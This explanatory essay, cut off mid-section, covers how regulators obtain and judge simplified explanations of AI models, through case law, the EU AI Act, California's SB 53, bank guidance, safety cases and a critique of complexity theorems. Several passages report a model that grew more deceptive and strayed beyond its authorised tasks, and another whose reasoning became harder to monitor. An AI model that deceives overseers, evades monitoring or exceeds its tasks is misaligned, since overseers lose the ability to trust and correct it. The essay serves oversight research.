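# Explaining complex AI models to regulators: what intelligible summaries can and cannot show

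## Regulatory decisions and explanations of AI models

An artificial intelligence (AI) model is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs using a procedure learned largely from data rather than rules written by a programmer. Lenders use such models to score loan applicants, hospitals use them to decide whom to test, and the public asks them questions. Regulators, the public authorities that oversee these uses, have to decide whether a firm may deploy a model, on what conditions, and what to do if it causes harm. They seldom decide by studying the model itself, because a large model can contain billions of numerical parameters and the firm that built it may treat them as a trade secret. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, regulators and compliance officers instead work from compliance reports, audit findings, notices of adverse events and evidence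 that a system has strayed from its approved use. Testing a model independently is often just as hard. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) attributes weak enforcement partly to poor access, since regulators who cannot run a model on new data and check its responses have great difficulty gathering evidence of illegal behaviour.

An explanation is any simplified description of a model that someone receives in order to decide about it. Authorities differ on what it should achieve. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, compares definitions of "explainability" and finds no common one. US agencies define it as how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers, defines it as how far a person can understand the model's workings in non-technical terms,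 so a long technical file might meet the US definition but not the British one. The OECD's definition is about whether the people affected by an outcome can understand how the system arrived at it.

### Models, descriptions and decisions

Much of the theory ignores how a model works internally. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) treats an AI system as a function f: X → Y, which assigns an output f(x) in a set Y to every input x in a set X. For a credit-scoring model, X contains all possible credit files and Y contains the numbers from 0 to 1. For a chatbot, X contains all possible requests and Y contains all possible replies. Two programs with different code count as the same function if they give the same output for every input.

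In *Unpacking the Black Box*, an economic study of how a regulator might oversee a firm's algorithm, Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021) represent explanation as a second function, E, which takes whole models as inputs. It maps a model f from a very large set of possible models to a description E(f) from a much smaller set. The set of descriptions is smaller because the regulator can absorb only so much or the firm will disclose only so much. With fewer descriptions than models, many models must share a description.

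One of their examples is a manager who scores job applicants on whether they have a college degree and whether their CV has gaps. Suppose the company that oversees the manager sees only the average score of applicants with a degree and the average score of those without, and that 30% of each group have a gap. The two scoring rules below, which use invented numbers, then have the same description, an average of 0.60 with a degree and 0.40 without.

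| Applicant | Score under rule A | Score under rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Degree, no gap | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Degree, gap | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| No degree, no gap | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| No degree, gap | 0.40 | 0.19 |

Rule A ignores career gaps, while rule B subtracts 0.30 for having one. If women have career gaps more often than men, rule B puts them at a disadvantage that the description doesn't show.

A regulatory decision is a choice of action based on E(f), such as approving the model, approving it with conditions, ordering a recall or imposing a fine. In Blattner and colleagues' set-up, the regulator announces which descriptions are acceptable, and the firm may then deploy any model that has one of them. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues discuss other conditions that financial supervisors can impose, such as confining complex models to certain categories of risk or setting a floor under the capital requirement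 that a bank's model can produce. But if the regulator bases its decision on the description alone, it must treat rules A and B the same way, however closely it reads that description. To show the regulator a difference between them, the company would need a different description or another kind of evidence.

An explanation therefore never adds information to what the model already contains. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) proves a version of this for single predictions. A perfect reasoner who already has the input and the prediction gains nothing from an explanation that is a function of the two. By the same logic, a regulator with full access to f and unlimited time and skill would not need E(f). Explanations are useful because real regulators lack at least one of these.

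### A credit score and an AI assistant

How much the lost information matters depends on where the harm lies, and two cases sit far apart in this respect.

In the empirical half of their study, Blattner and colleagues used about 300,000 US credit bureau files of people who had opened a credit card in 2012 to build a model that a lender might use to predict whether each borrower would default within 24 months. The model uses boosted trees, a method that adds together many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the trees before it. It draws on 518 variables, including default histories, debt balances and recent credit inquiries. The supervisor sees a linear formula that uses five of these variables. The files are real, but the lender and the supervisor are simulated. One version of the supervisor dislikes differences in average score between majority and minority borrowers, while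 the other cares only about how well the score predicts repayment in an economic downturn. The choice of the five variables matters for both versions.

In the other case, which is hypothetical, an AI assistant answers requests from the public and does something dangerous on one request in ten million, such as giving workable instructions for making a toxic gas. All its other replies are acceptable. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) notes that people send billions of queries a day to language models, the kind of AI behind such assistants. At one billion queries a day, this assistant would fail about a hundred times daily, even though its failure rate would be very low for many products. Its regulator is looking for a handful of dangerous replies among a very large number of harmless ones, whereas the credit supervisor is looking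 for a bias that runs through thousands of ordinary decisions.

### Kinds of explanation

A local explanation concerns one output, such as why the lender's model gave a particular applicant a low score, while a global explanation concerns the model's behaviour as a whole. *Regulating Inscrutable Systems* (2017), a set of lecture slides on law and machine learning, distinguishes more finely between what happened in an individual decision, how the system makes decisions, and why it makes them that way. Anyone who knew the "how" completely could work out the "what" for every applicant, but could not work out the "how" from individual decisions alone, because any finite set of them is compatible with many different rules. The "why" covers assumptions and design choices, such as whether the lender set out to predict creditworthiness or to maximise profit. Someone has to ask the lender about these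 because they cannot be inferred from the model.

Explanations also differ in whether they relate a model's inputs to its outputs or describe the internal steps between them. Approval and recall concern the whole model, so a local explanation is a poor fit for them. For compliance and forensic uses, *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) holds that an explanation should not only be global but also draw on the model's inner workings. It urges extreme caution with techniques that cannot readily supply this, because checks on them must then rest at least partly on statistical behaviour. Three of the four kinds of explanation below describe behaviour.

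A **surrogate model** is a simple model that imitates a complex one. The credit supervisor's five-variable formula is an example. Of all linear formulas in those five variables, it has the smallest average squared difference between its predictions and the lender's scores. A surrogate can also be local, imitating the complex model only for inputs similar to a particular case.

**Influence scores** quantify how much each input contributes to an output. The standard example is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017. It takes the difference between the model's output for one case and its average output, and divides it among the inputs using the Shapley value, a game-theory formula for sharing a joint gain among players. If an applicant's predicted chance of repayment is 0.20 below average, SHAP might assign 0.12 of the shortfall to past arrears, 0.05 to high balances and the remaining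 0.03 to everything else. Analysts often average the sizes of these contributions over many applicants to rank the variables across the whole model.

A **test summary** reports how a model behaved on a sample of inputs. For language models, these samples are small compared with the number of inputs the model receives once deployed. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives the size of a typical evaluation set as hundreds to thousands of queries.

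**Mechanistic interpretability** research explains the outputs of a neural network, a model built from layers of simple numerical units, in terms of its internal computations. A researcher might identify internal features that become active when a request to an AI assistant concerns poisons, then trace how they affect the reply. This approach is attractive because a mechanism that produces dangerous replies exists inside the network even if no tester has found a request that triggers it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), which matches explanation methods to their uses in governance, assigns mechanistic interpretability to researchers and rates it as immature and not yet a compliance instrument.

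### Average error, worst error and rare failure

Fidelity is how closely an explanation's predictions match the model's own outputs. It fits surrogate models best, because a surrogate is a function g with the same inputs and outputs as f. Rao reserves the word "explanation" for such functions. Neither a ranking of influential variables nor a test report contains a prediction about the next applicant, so neither has a fidelity until someone adds assumptions that turn it into predictions.

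Write d(f(x), g(x)) for the gap between model and surrogate on input x. For the credit score this could be the difference between two predicted probabilities of repayment. There are two common ways to boil all the gaps down to one number. Expected error is the average gap when inputs come from a stated distribution D, such as last year's applicants:

expected error = 𝔼[d(f(x), g(x))], with x drawn from D

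Worst-case error is the largest gap on any permitted input:

worst-case error = sup d(f(x), g(x)), over all x in X

Here 𝔼 stands for the average and "sup" for the largest value, or the limit that the gaps approach if none is largest. Expected error cannot exceed worst-case error, because an average cannot exceed the largest value included in it. As Rao notes, a guarantee about the worst case therefore also applies to the average, but not vice versa.

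Expected error and worst-case error can differ widely, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a surrogate's score differs from the lender's by 0.01 for 999 of every 1,000 applicants and by 0.90 for the remaining one. Its expected error is about 0.011, and its worst-case error is 0.90. If a recession then changes who applies, and the unusual kind of applicant becomes a tenth of the total, the expected error rises to about 0.10, though neither the model nor the surrogate has changed. An expected error therefore means little without knowing the distribution of applicants used to calculate it.

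Tail probability is a different sort of quantity. It measures how often the model does harm, and makes no comparison with any explanation. Let C be a test that returns 1 if an output is harmful and 0 if not. In the formulation of Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, the quantity of interest is

tail probability = Pr[C(f(x)) = 1], with x drawn from D

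This probability also depends on D. For the assistant, it is one in ten million (10⁻⁷) when D is ordinary public requests. Wu and Hilton warn that a model can behave well on average and still produce highly undesirable outputs on very rare inputs, which become much more common if people look for them.

When the model is an assistant, f is usually random, because the assistant chooses its words partly by chance. The same request can therefore draw a safe reply thousands of times and a dangerous one once. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five models trained for safety. One of these, Llama-3.1-8B, gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each request once, choosing the most likely next word at every step. When the researchers drew 10,000 random replies to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful reply. For a model of this kind, the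 tail probability has to average over random draws of both the request and the reply.

### Clear, true and relevant

When people call an explanation good, they might mean that a person can follow it, that it is true of the model, or that it is relevant to the decision at hand, and they often don't distinguish between these.

*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), official guidance written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, treats "meaningful" and "explanation accuracy" as separate principles. An explanation is meaningful if its intended recipient understands it, and accurate if it correctly reflects how the system reached its output. Explanation accuracy is also distinct from the accuracy of the decision, since a lender's model can be wrong about a borrower even when the explanation of how it scored that borrower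 is right. Phillips and colleagues acknowledge that the two principles can conflict, because a brief explanation omits details, but including them may make it too hard for its audience to follow.

Research on language models makes the same distinction in different terms. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) uses "plausibility" for how convincing an explanation is to people and "faithfulness" for how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. In its example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in that case, since the judge has no reason to doubt it. Researchers have no settled way to detect such explanations. They cannot observe a model's reasoning directly, so they rely on proxies, whose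 results can vary with the task and the model. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem.

A surrogate model can have high fidelity, meaning that its outputs closely match the original model's, without being faithful to how the original model reaches those outputs. For example, a surrogate that uses postcode could closely match a lender's scores even if the lender's model uses income and not postcode, provided the two are correlated among applicants. The surrogate would be good enough to predict next month's approvals, but it would lead a supervisor to conclude wrongly that the lender uses postcode.

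Discussions of clarity and accuracy tend to leave out relevance. Guo and colleagues propose to value an explanation by how much it improves a specified decision, measured as the expected result of deciding with it minus the expected result of deciding without it. By this measure, even a clear and accurate explanation has no value if the regulator would take the same action whatever it contained. For example, a report that an assistant answered 1,000 test requests without a dangerous reply is easy to understand and may be true. But it gives a regulator almost no help in distinguishing an assistant that never fails from one that fails once in ten million requests, because the second would produce the same report 99.99% of the time. The report would be quite informative about an assistant that might fail once in a hundred requests. Similarly, the lender's five-variable formula might settle whether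 the score penalises past arrears but be of little use to a supervisor concerned with the gap between majority and minority borrowers.

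## What regulators can demand and what they receive

The law entitles different people to different explanations. A person rejected by a model needs to know enough to object. A business that has bought a model needs to know when to rely on it, and a regulator needs to know enough to decide whether it may stay on the market. All three get most of their information from the company under scrutiny.

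### People affected by a decision

In the leading European case, an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a phone contract costing €10 a month. The credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated the customer, known in the court papers as CK, a poor risk in an automated assessment. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people in her position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Dun & Bradstreet sent CK a score and told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. The score suggested very good credit standing, which contradicted the assessment behind the refusal.

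A court in Vienna asked an expert what the company would have to disclose. The expert's list included CK's data, the mathematical formula, and the value the company had given her for each factor. So that she could check them, the expert also wanted the company to disclose a list of scores the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held instead that CK had a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets that standard, and the company must explain the calculation even if it is complex. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how much a change in her data would have changed the result.

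The Court tied this standard to a person's decision about whether and how to contest the outcome. The GDPR gives people the right to challenge certain automated decisions, and the Court reasoned that they cannot do so effectively without understanding the reasons. Under the hiring manager's rule B, which subtracts 0.30 for a career gap, an applicant with a degree and a gap scores 0.39. If the pass mark is 0.50, she fails, but she would have passed with 0.69 without the gap. With an explanation of the kind the Court suggested, she would learn that she was rejected because of the gap, which the company overseeing the manager could not see from the group averages. She would not learn whether the rule turns away more women than men. Her explanation could prompt a complaint of discrimination, but an authority would need many other applicants' scores to settle it.

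The words "actually applied" also rule out an explanation that is clear but untrue. If the Vienna court confirms the mismatch between CK's two assessments, Dun & Bradstreet must explain it. For very complex models, the demands for simplicity and truth may conflict. Rao argues that no rule can secure unrestricted capability, simple explanations and negligible error at once.

Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that it could withhold anything further as a trade secret. The Court held that a company making this claim must give the allegedly secret information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The same applies to other people's personal data, such as the scores on the expert's list. The Court also found that an Austrian law was incompatible with the GDPR because, as a rule, it denied access whenever that would compromise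 a trade secret. The authority can therefore see more than the customer, and it is likely to be the one that does any thorough check of the company's explanation.

### Businesses that use someone else's system

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires suppliers of "high-risk" systems, which include most systems for scoring people's creditworthiness, to design them so that the businesses deploying them can interpret their output and use it appropriately. The supplier must also provide instructions that state the system's intended purpose, its measured accuracy and the known circumstances in which it could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. Where appropriate, the instructions must report how well the system performs for particular groups of people.

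This information helps a lender decide whether to buy a scoring model, which applicants to use it on and when a loan officer should overrule it. Error rates for the self-employed, for example, would probably help a loan officer more than a list of the model's most influential variables.

Article 13 does not yet apply, because an amending law of July 2026 delayed it (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). The rules for high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). Until then, a lender that wants this information from a supplier may have to negotiate for it. Many financial firms evidently lack it. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority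 in which half of the respondents said they only partly understood the AI they used, because it came from third parties.

### Banks and models that resist explanation

Bank supervisors have dealt with opaque models for decades. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, issued guidance on examining credit-scoring models in 1997. Few supervisory guidelines mention explainability by name, but Pérez-Cruz and colleagues find it implied in many of their provisions, such as those requiring a bank's board to understand its models. They also point out that the models that are hardest to explain tend to face the strictest demands for explanation, because the guidelines apply most strictly to the riskiest models and a model that nobody can explain tends to get a high risk rating.

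Supervisors have differed over what to do when a bank cannot explain a model it bought. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates tells banks to treat a model they do not fully understand as unfit for purpose. American guidance from 2011 instead allowed banks to rely more on varying the model's inputs and comparing it with other models.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues favour limited exceptions. A bank could use a model that falls somewhat short of the explainability standard if it performed significantly and unambiguously better than simpler ones. In return, the bank would have to accept safeguards, such as frequent stability tests, closer human oversight and "circuit breakers" that stop the model automatically in extreme conditions, and be ready to withdraw the model quickly.

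Accepting evidence of performance and control in place of an explanation works fairly well for credit scoring. Borrowers default regularly, so a bank can compare predictions with results and withdraw a model that is getting worse. It works less well for the AI assistant, whose average performance would look excellent until it gave a dangerous reply. A circuit breaker that trips afterwards would not prevent that reply.

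In April 2026 the US banking agencies replaced the 2011 guidance with a looser text. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* says that examining a model's theoretical construction may be impractical, and suggests "interpretability measures" or comparison with other models as alternatives. It also describes checking a model's outputs against real outcomes. Supervisors will not criticize a bank for ignoring the guidance, but they can still act against unsafe practices that result from poor model risk management. The OCC bulletin announcing the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026), also withdrew a 2021 handbook booklet. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, that booklet had called for determining whether a hard-to-evaluate model was explainable enough for its use.

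The April guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions. In November the OCC (2026) issued a separate framework to help its examiners assess banks' use of these systems, which it calls "super intelligence". The OCC suggests classifying each use by its potential consequences, the authority the bank has given the system and the degree of human oversight, rather than by technical sophistication. A simple program that can start payments might therefore rank as riskier than an advanced model that only helps draft internal documents.

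Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) reports that the framework still includes explainability as one of several risk factors, including reversibility and autonomy. It also says that monitoring may cover both average performance and infrequent events that could cause material harm. That is the right distinction for an AI assistant, but the framework creates no enforceable requirement to monitor either.

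### Authorities that oversee general-purpose models

In the EU, the European Commission enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, through its AI Office. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives the starting date as 2 August 2026. Articles 91 to 93 of the Act set out the Commission's main powers.

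Under Article 91, the Commission can demand the technical documentation that developers must keep and any other information it needs to assess compliance. For the most powerful models, the documentation includes the results of the developer's own evaluations. Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts. The office can get access to the model through a programming interface or other means, including the source code. Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a developer to comply with its obligations, to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

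These powers go well beyond reading summaries, but regulators still tend to start with the developer's account. The AI Office can evaluate a model for compliance only if the information it obtained under Article 91 was insufficient. It can also investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel, but someone has to suspect a problem first. Staffing is another limit. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the office as badly under-resourced for its mandate and notes that developers are watching whether it will demand information routinely or only in exceptional cases.

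California relies more on publication. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

| What a large developer must produce | Recipient | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| A framework for managing catastrophic risk | The public | Annual review; changes published within 30 days |
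| A transparency report, with summaries of its risk assessments | The public | On or before release of a new model |
| Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments for models in internal use | California's Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
| A report of any critical safety incident | California's Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days of discovery |

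"Catastrophic" here covers only certain kinds of incident, such as help with making a biological weapon, that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Developers may redact their public documents to protect trade secrets or security, as long as they justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years. Under SB 53 the developer initially decides what to withhold, whereas in CK's case an authority or court decides what stays secret. A developer that makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million.

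*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the reasoning behind California's SB 53. Companies hold much of the relevant expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims, though the checking is less developed. An official can tell from the documents alone whether a developer published a framework, reported on time and contradicted itself. Finding out whether the safeguards work requires tests on the model or access to the developer's records, and SB 53 grants no equivalent of the AI Office's power to run evaluations. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues conclude that California will need to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and ensure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. They see the law mainly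 as a way to generate evidence for later policy, which is a more modest aim than certifying that today's models are safe.

### The documents that developers write

The best-known of these documents is the system card, which a developer publishes with a new model to report its tests, safeguards and known problems. Risk reports focus on whether the remaining danger is acceptable. Developers that sign the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary code for showing compliance with the AI Act, must send the AI Office such a report before putting one of the most powerful models on the market. Developers write both documents, although outside testers may contribute.

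In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that such documents present judgements as if they were technical findings. One of her examples comes from the system card for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. During capability tests, the model sometimes refused to attempt a task, so it was unclear whether it could have succeeded. OpenAI counted these refusals as successes. If a model completed 20 of 100 dangerous tasks and refused 30, this rule would put its capability at 50% instead of 20%. OpenAI disclosed the rule, which reflects a preference for overestimating danger rather than missing it. But a reader who sees only the 50% could mistake it for a plain measurement.

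Her second example matters more for the decision to release. The same card reported that OpenAI found it harder to monitor the model's reasoning and that the results had become less reliable. OpenAI released the model anyway. It relied mainly on the model's alignment, its tendency to behave as intended, as a safeguard, and committed to accepting no further loss in its ability to monitor the model's reasoning. More testing could measure the decline in monitoring but could not settle how much is acceptable.

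Martino Lena wants the AI Office to publish a list of the points in a model's development where such choices arise. Developers would have to record what they decided at each point and why, so that the office could compare companies and challenge outliers. This would improve on the current Code, which she argues developers can comply with while disclosing little. Firms whose aims differ from the regulator's would also have less room to disclose selectively. The office still could not tell from these records which choices were right, and she does not propose that regulators set fixed safety standards.

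Safety cases go further than system cards because they contain an argument. They come from industries such as nuclear power and railways, where an operator has to argue, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A safety case for the AI assistant might start from the claim that the assistant will hardly ever give the public workable instructions for making a toxic gas. This claim could rest on two others, that the model refuses nearly all such requests and that a separate filter catches nearly all the dangerous replies that remain. Test results would support each of the two.

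Setting out the argument in a safety case helps a reader find its weak point. Suppose that the model answers one dangerous request in 1,000 and that the filter misses one dangerous reply in 1,000. The developer could multiply the two rates and claim a failure rate of one in a million dangerous requests, but only if the two failures are independent. If the same disguised wording gets past both the model and the filter, the true rate could be as high as one in 1,000. A regulator can ask for evidence of independence without knowing how either component works. The weakness of a safety case is that its author chooses the top-level claim, the acceptable level of risk and which objections to answer.

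### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. In late September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that the company had dropped the plan. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said that the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

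These accounts describe the kind of problem OpenAI found, but to judge the decision, an outsider would need to know how large the problem was. "More deception" could mean a rise from one conversation in 100,000 to two, or from one in 100 to ten. The outsider would also need to know what the tests counted as deception and whether OpenAI set the pass mark before it saw the results.

The report of failure is fairly credible, because OpenAI had commercial reasons to release the model. It is harder to infer anything about the models OpenAI did release. The company launched GPT-6 Astra despite less reliable monitoring, and in November it released GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to the shelved model. OpenAI may have fixed the problem in the successor, or it may have judged the problem differently. A regulator could find out by comparing the shelved model's results with the successor's on the same tests.

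SB 53 would not necessarily require OpenAI to disclose those results. The law requires a transparency report when a developer releases a model, so a shelved model does not need one. A model's deception of its developer can count as a critical safety incident, but not if it occurs in an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour. If OpenAI used the model internally, its periodic summaries to the Office of Emergency Services might cover the risks.

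OpenAI has since described stricter internal rules in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It has introduced safety cases and requires one review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before release. It says the stricter requirements are slowing its releases. In principle, under a safety-case rule, staff who want to release a model must argue that it is safe instead of waiting for someone else to find a fault. The rule's value to a regulator depends largely on whether the regulator can see the argument and any unfavourable results behind it.

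### Reviewing procedure in place of substance

Judges have long disagreed about how to oversee decisions they lack the training to make. In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA*, a 1976 case about lead in petrol, the American appeals judge David Bazelon argued that technically untrained judges could not reliably review scientific evidence and should concentrate on whether the agency had used a process that exposed its reasoning to criticism. His colleague Harold Leventhal replied that judges had to learn enough of the science to do their job. In a 1978 case about the Vermont Yankee nuclear plant, the Supreme Court stopped courts from imposing extra procedures on agencies. But courts still ask whether an agency considered the relevant data and gave a reasoned explanation for its decision.

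The case for treating AI developers similarly is that a generalist can answer many useful questions about procedure, such as whether the reviewers were independent of the team that built the model, whether the pass mark was set before the results were known, and whether anyone with authority overruled an objection. The April 2026 banking guidance takes this approach in its principle of "effective challenge", under which critics should have relevant expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the bank to bring about changes. A supervisor can check all three without repeating the critics' analysis.

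An unsafe system can still pass a sound procedure. The Federal Reserve concedes in the same guidance that material risk can remain even after sound modelling and rigorous validation. The problem is worse for AI models whose developers lack reliable tests, because even conscientious reviewers can only weigh the evidence the tests produce. Martino Lena adds that adding experts does not solve the problem if they still grade the model against the developer's own standards.

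How much a completed procedure should reassure a regulator depends on how often that procedure approves unsafe models, which the paperwork may not show. Suppose one model in ten is unsafe and a review approves 99% of safe models. If it also approves 95% of unsafe ones, approval lowers the chance that a model is unsafe only from 10% to about 9.6%. If it approves only 20% of unsafe ones, the chance falls to about 2.2%.

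A regulator can investigate this difference without understanding the model. It could ask the developer to run the review on models with planted faults and report how many the review caught. The result would apply only to the kinds of fault planted. Choosing realistic faults also takes expertise, so a generalist regulator may have to appoint an expert, as the Vienna court did.

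## How closely a simple explanation can match a complex model

In CK's case, the EU court asked Dun & Bradstreet for an explanation that was concise and true to the company's actual calculation. Whether a company can give one depends on how complicated its calculation is. Rao studies this problem with algorithmic information theory, which measures how long a description an object needs. Some of Rao's theorems are weaker than they appear, and some are false as printed. Once corrected, they still give a fairly good idea of which models a short explanation can match.

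### Simplicity measured in bits

The Kolmogorov complexity of a function g, written K(g), is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that computes g. A rule that approves every applicant with an income above €30,000 has a short program, however many applicants there are. If a lender instead tossed a coin for each of a million applicants, the shortest program that reproduced its decisions would almost certainly be not much shorter than a list of the results.

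The choice of programming language matters little, because a translator of fixed length can turn programs in one language into programs in another. But no procedure can calculate K(g) for every function, so the measure is better suited to proving limits than to grading the explanation a regulator receives. Any written description of g still gives an upper bound on K(g). For the credit supervisor's formula, identifying the five variables among the 518 takes about 39 bits, and the six numbers take 192 bits at 32 bits each. The total is about 231 bits, plus some fixed instructions for multiplying and adding.

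Rao counts an explanation as interpretable if its complexity is at most k, a limit that stands for how much a person can take in. There are fewer than 2^(k+1) programs of k bits or less, so there are fewer than 2^(k+1) such explanations to choose from. Two definitions then describe the trade-off for a model f:

ε_f(k) = the smallest error of any explanation g with K(g) ≤ k

κ_f(δ) = the smallest k at which some explanation has an error of at most δ

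The error can be expected or worst-case. If a regulator demands an explanation of at most k bits with an error of at most δ, and κ_f(δ) is larger than k, no firm can comply for that model. Rao concludes that a rule should state both a maximum length and a maximum error, and that a demand for "full explainability" with no stated tolerance is unworkable for complex models. This advice is sound and doesn't depend on any of the faulty theorems.

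A short explanation can still be unintelligible. A pseudorandom number generator takes only a few lines of code, yet nobody can predict its output by reading them. In *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, Suzuki and Wang (2026) treat shortness as necessary for understanding but not sufficient. Necessity is enough for an impossibility proof, because if no short explanation exists, no intelligible one does either.

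### The gap theorem and the regulatory theorem

According to Rao's complexity gap theorem, an explanation whose complexity is lower than the model's by more than a constant must differ from the model on at least one input. To see why, suppose the explanation g matched the model f on every input. Then g's program would also compute f. But g's program is shorter than K(f), the length of the shortest program that computes f, which is a contradiction.

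The theorem therefore follows almost directly from the definition of K. It does not establish which input the two disagree on, how many such inputs there are or how far apart the outputs are. A lender's model and its surrogate might differ by 0.0001 on a single credit file that no real applicant will have. But for the AI assistant, the one input might be the request that elicits instructions for making a toxic gas.

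Rao also claims that any explanation simpler than the model must have a positive expected error. This is false when the model's extra complexity affects only its outputs for inputs that never occur under the chosen distribution. A simpler explanation can then have an expected error of zero, and would make errors only if the distribution changed to include those inputs.

A further theorem puts a lower limit on worst-case error, equal to the smallest distance between an output of the model and any other possible output. For a model that answers yes or no, the limit is a complete reversal of the answer. For a credit score reported in steps of 0.01, it is 0.01. If the score can take any value between 0 and 1, the limit is zero, so the theorem does not constrain the error.

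Rao's regulatory impossibility theorem, that no rule can secure unrestricted capability, simple explanations and negligible error at once, rests on this limit. The argument has four premises:

- If nothing restricts capabilities, models can be arbitrarily complex.
- People can understand explanations only up to some length.
- Errors below some threshold count as negligible.
- For a sufficiently complex model, the lower limit on the error exceeds that threshold.

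The first three are reasonable, but the fourth does not follow. The lower limit depends on the spacing of the outputs, not on the model's complexity. With scores in steps of 0.01, the limit is 0.01 whether the model has a thousand bits or a trillion. If the regulator regards an error of 0.02 as negligible, the proof produces no contradiction.

A framework that allows yes/no models of any complexity cannot guarantee that every model will have a short explanation that agrees with it on every input. But a credit supervisor would probably accept a less accurate explanation, such as one that is wrong about one applicant in 10,000. Showing that the framework cannot guarantee even that would require a theorem about average error.

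### Random functions

Rao's theorem on random functions is about average error. It applies to a function whose yes or no answer to each combination of n binary inputs is chosen by a coin toss. For n = 20 there are 1,048,576 inputs, so a full table of the answers takes 1,048,576 bits. Rao claims that, almost certainly, every explanation of up to about 2ⁿ − n bits is wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. For n = 20, this would apply even to explanations just over 20 bits shorter than the full table.

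The claim fails for a simple explanation that lists the correct answers for the first 60% of inputs and answers "no" to all the rest. It will be wrong on about half of the remaining 40%, so it errs on roughly 20% of all inputs while using only about 60% of the bits.

The mistake is near the end of the proof. For any fixed explanation, the chance that it agrees with a random function on at least three quarters of the inputs is at most e^(−2ⁿ/8), or about 2^(−0.18 × 2ⁿ). Rao then applies the union bound, which says that the chance of at least one explanation succeeding is no greater than the sum of their separate chances. With up to 2^(k+1) explanations, this sum is tiny when k is below about 0.18 × 2ⁿ. But the theorem allows k close to 2ⁿ, where the sum is far larger than one, so the bound doesn't rule out a successful explanation.

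Rate-distortion theory, which Claude Shannon developed to study lossy compression, gives the correct threshold. To describe a long series of fair coin tosses with a share D of the results wrong, one needs 1 − H(D) bits per toss, where

H(D) = −D log₂ D − (1 − D) log₂(1 − D)

For D = 1/4, this comes to about 0.19. Rao discusses rate-distortion theory elsewhere in the paper but does not use it to check the theorem. The formula gives the following values for a large random function.

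| Length of explanation, as a share of the full table | Lowest achievable share of wrong answers |
|---|---|
| 1% | 44% |
| 19% | 25% |
| 50% | 11% |
| 90% | 1.3% |

The correction matters mainly for explanations too long for anyone to read. For a large random function, an explanation of readable length would be a minute fraction of the table's length and would do little better than guessing. A version of the regulatory theorem therefore still holds. No framework can guarantee a short explanation with a low average error for every conceivable model, because some models behave like random functions, though a particular lender's model may not.

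### Smooth functions

The output of many models changes only gradually as their inputs change. A function f is L-Lipschitz if |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L‖x − y‖ for every pair of inputs x and y, so L limits how steeply the output can rise or fall. Suppose the model has d input variables, each scaled from 0 to 1.

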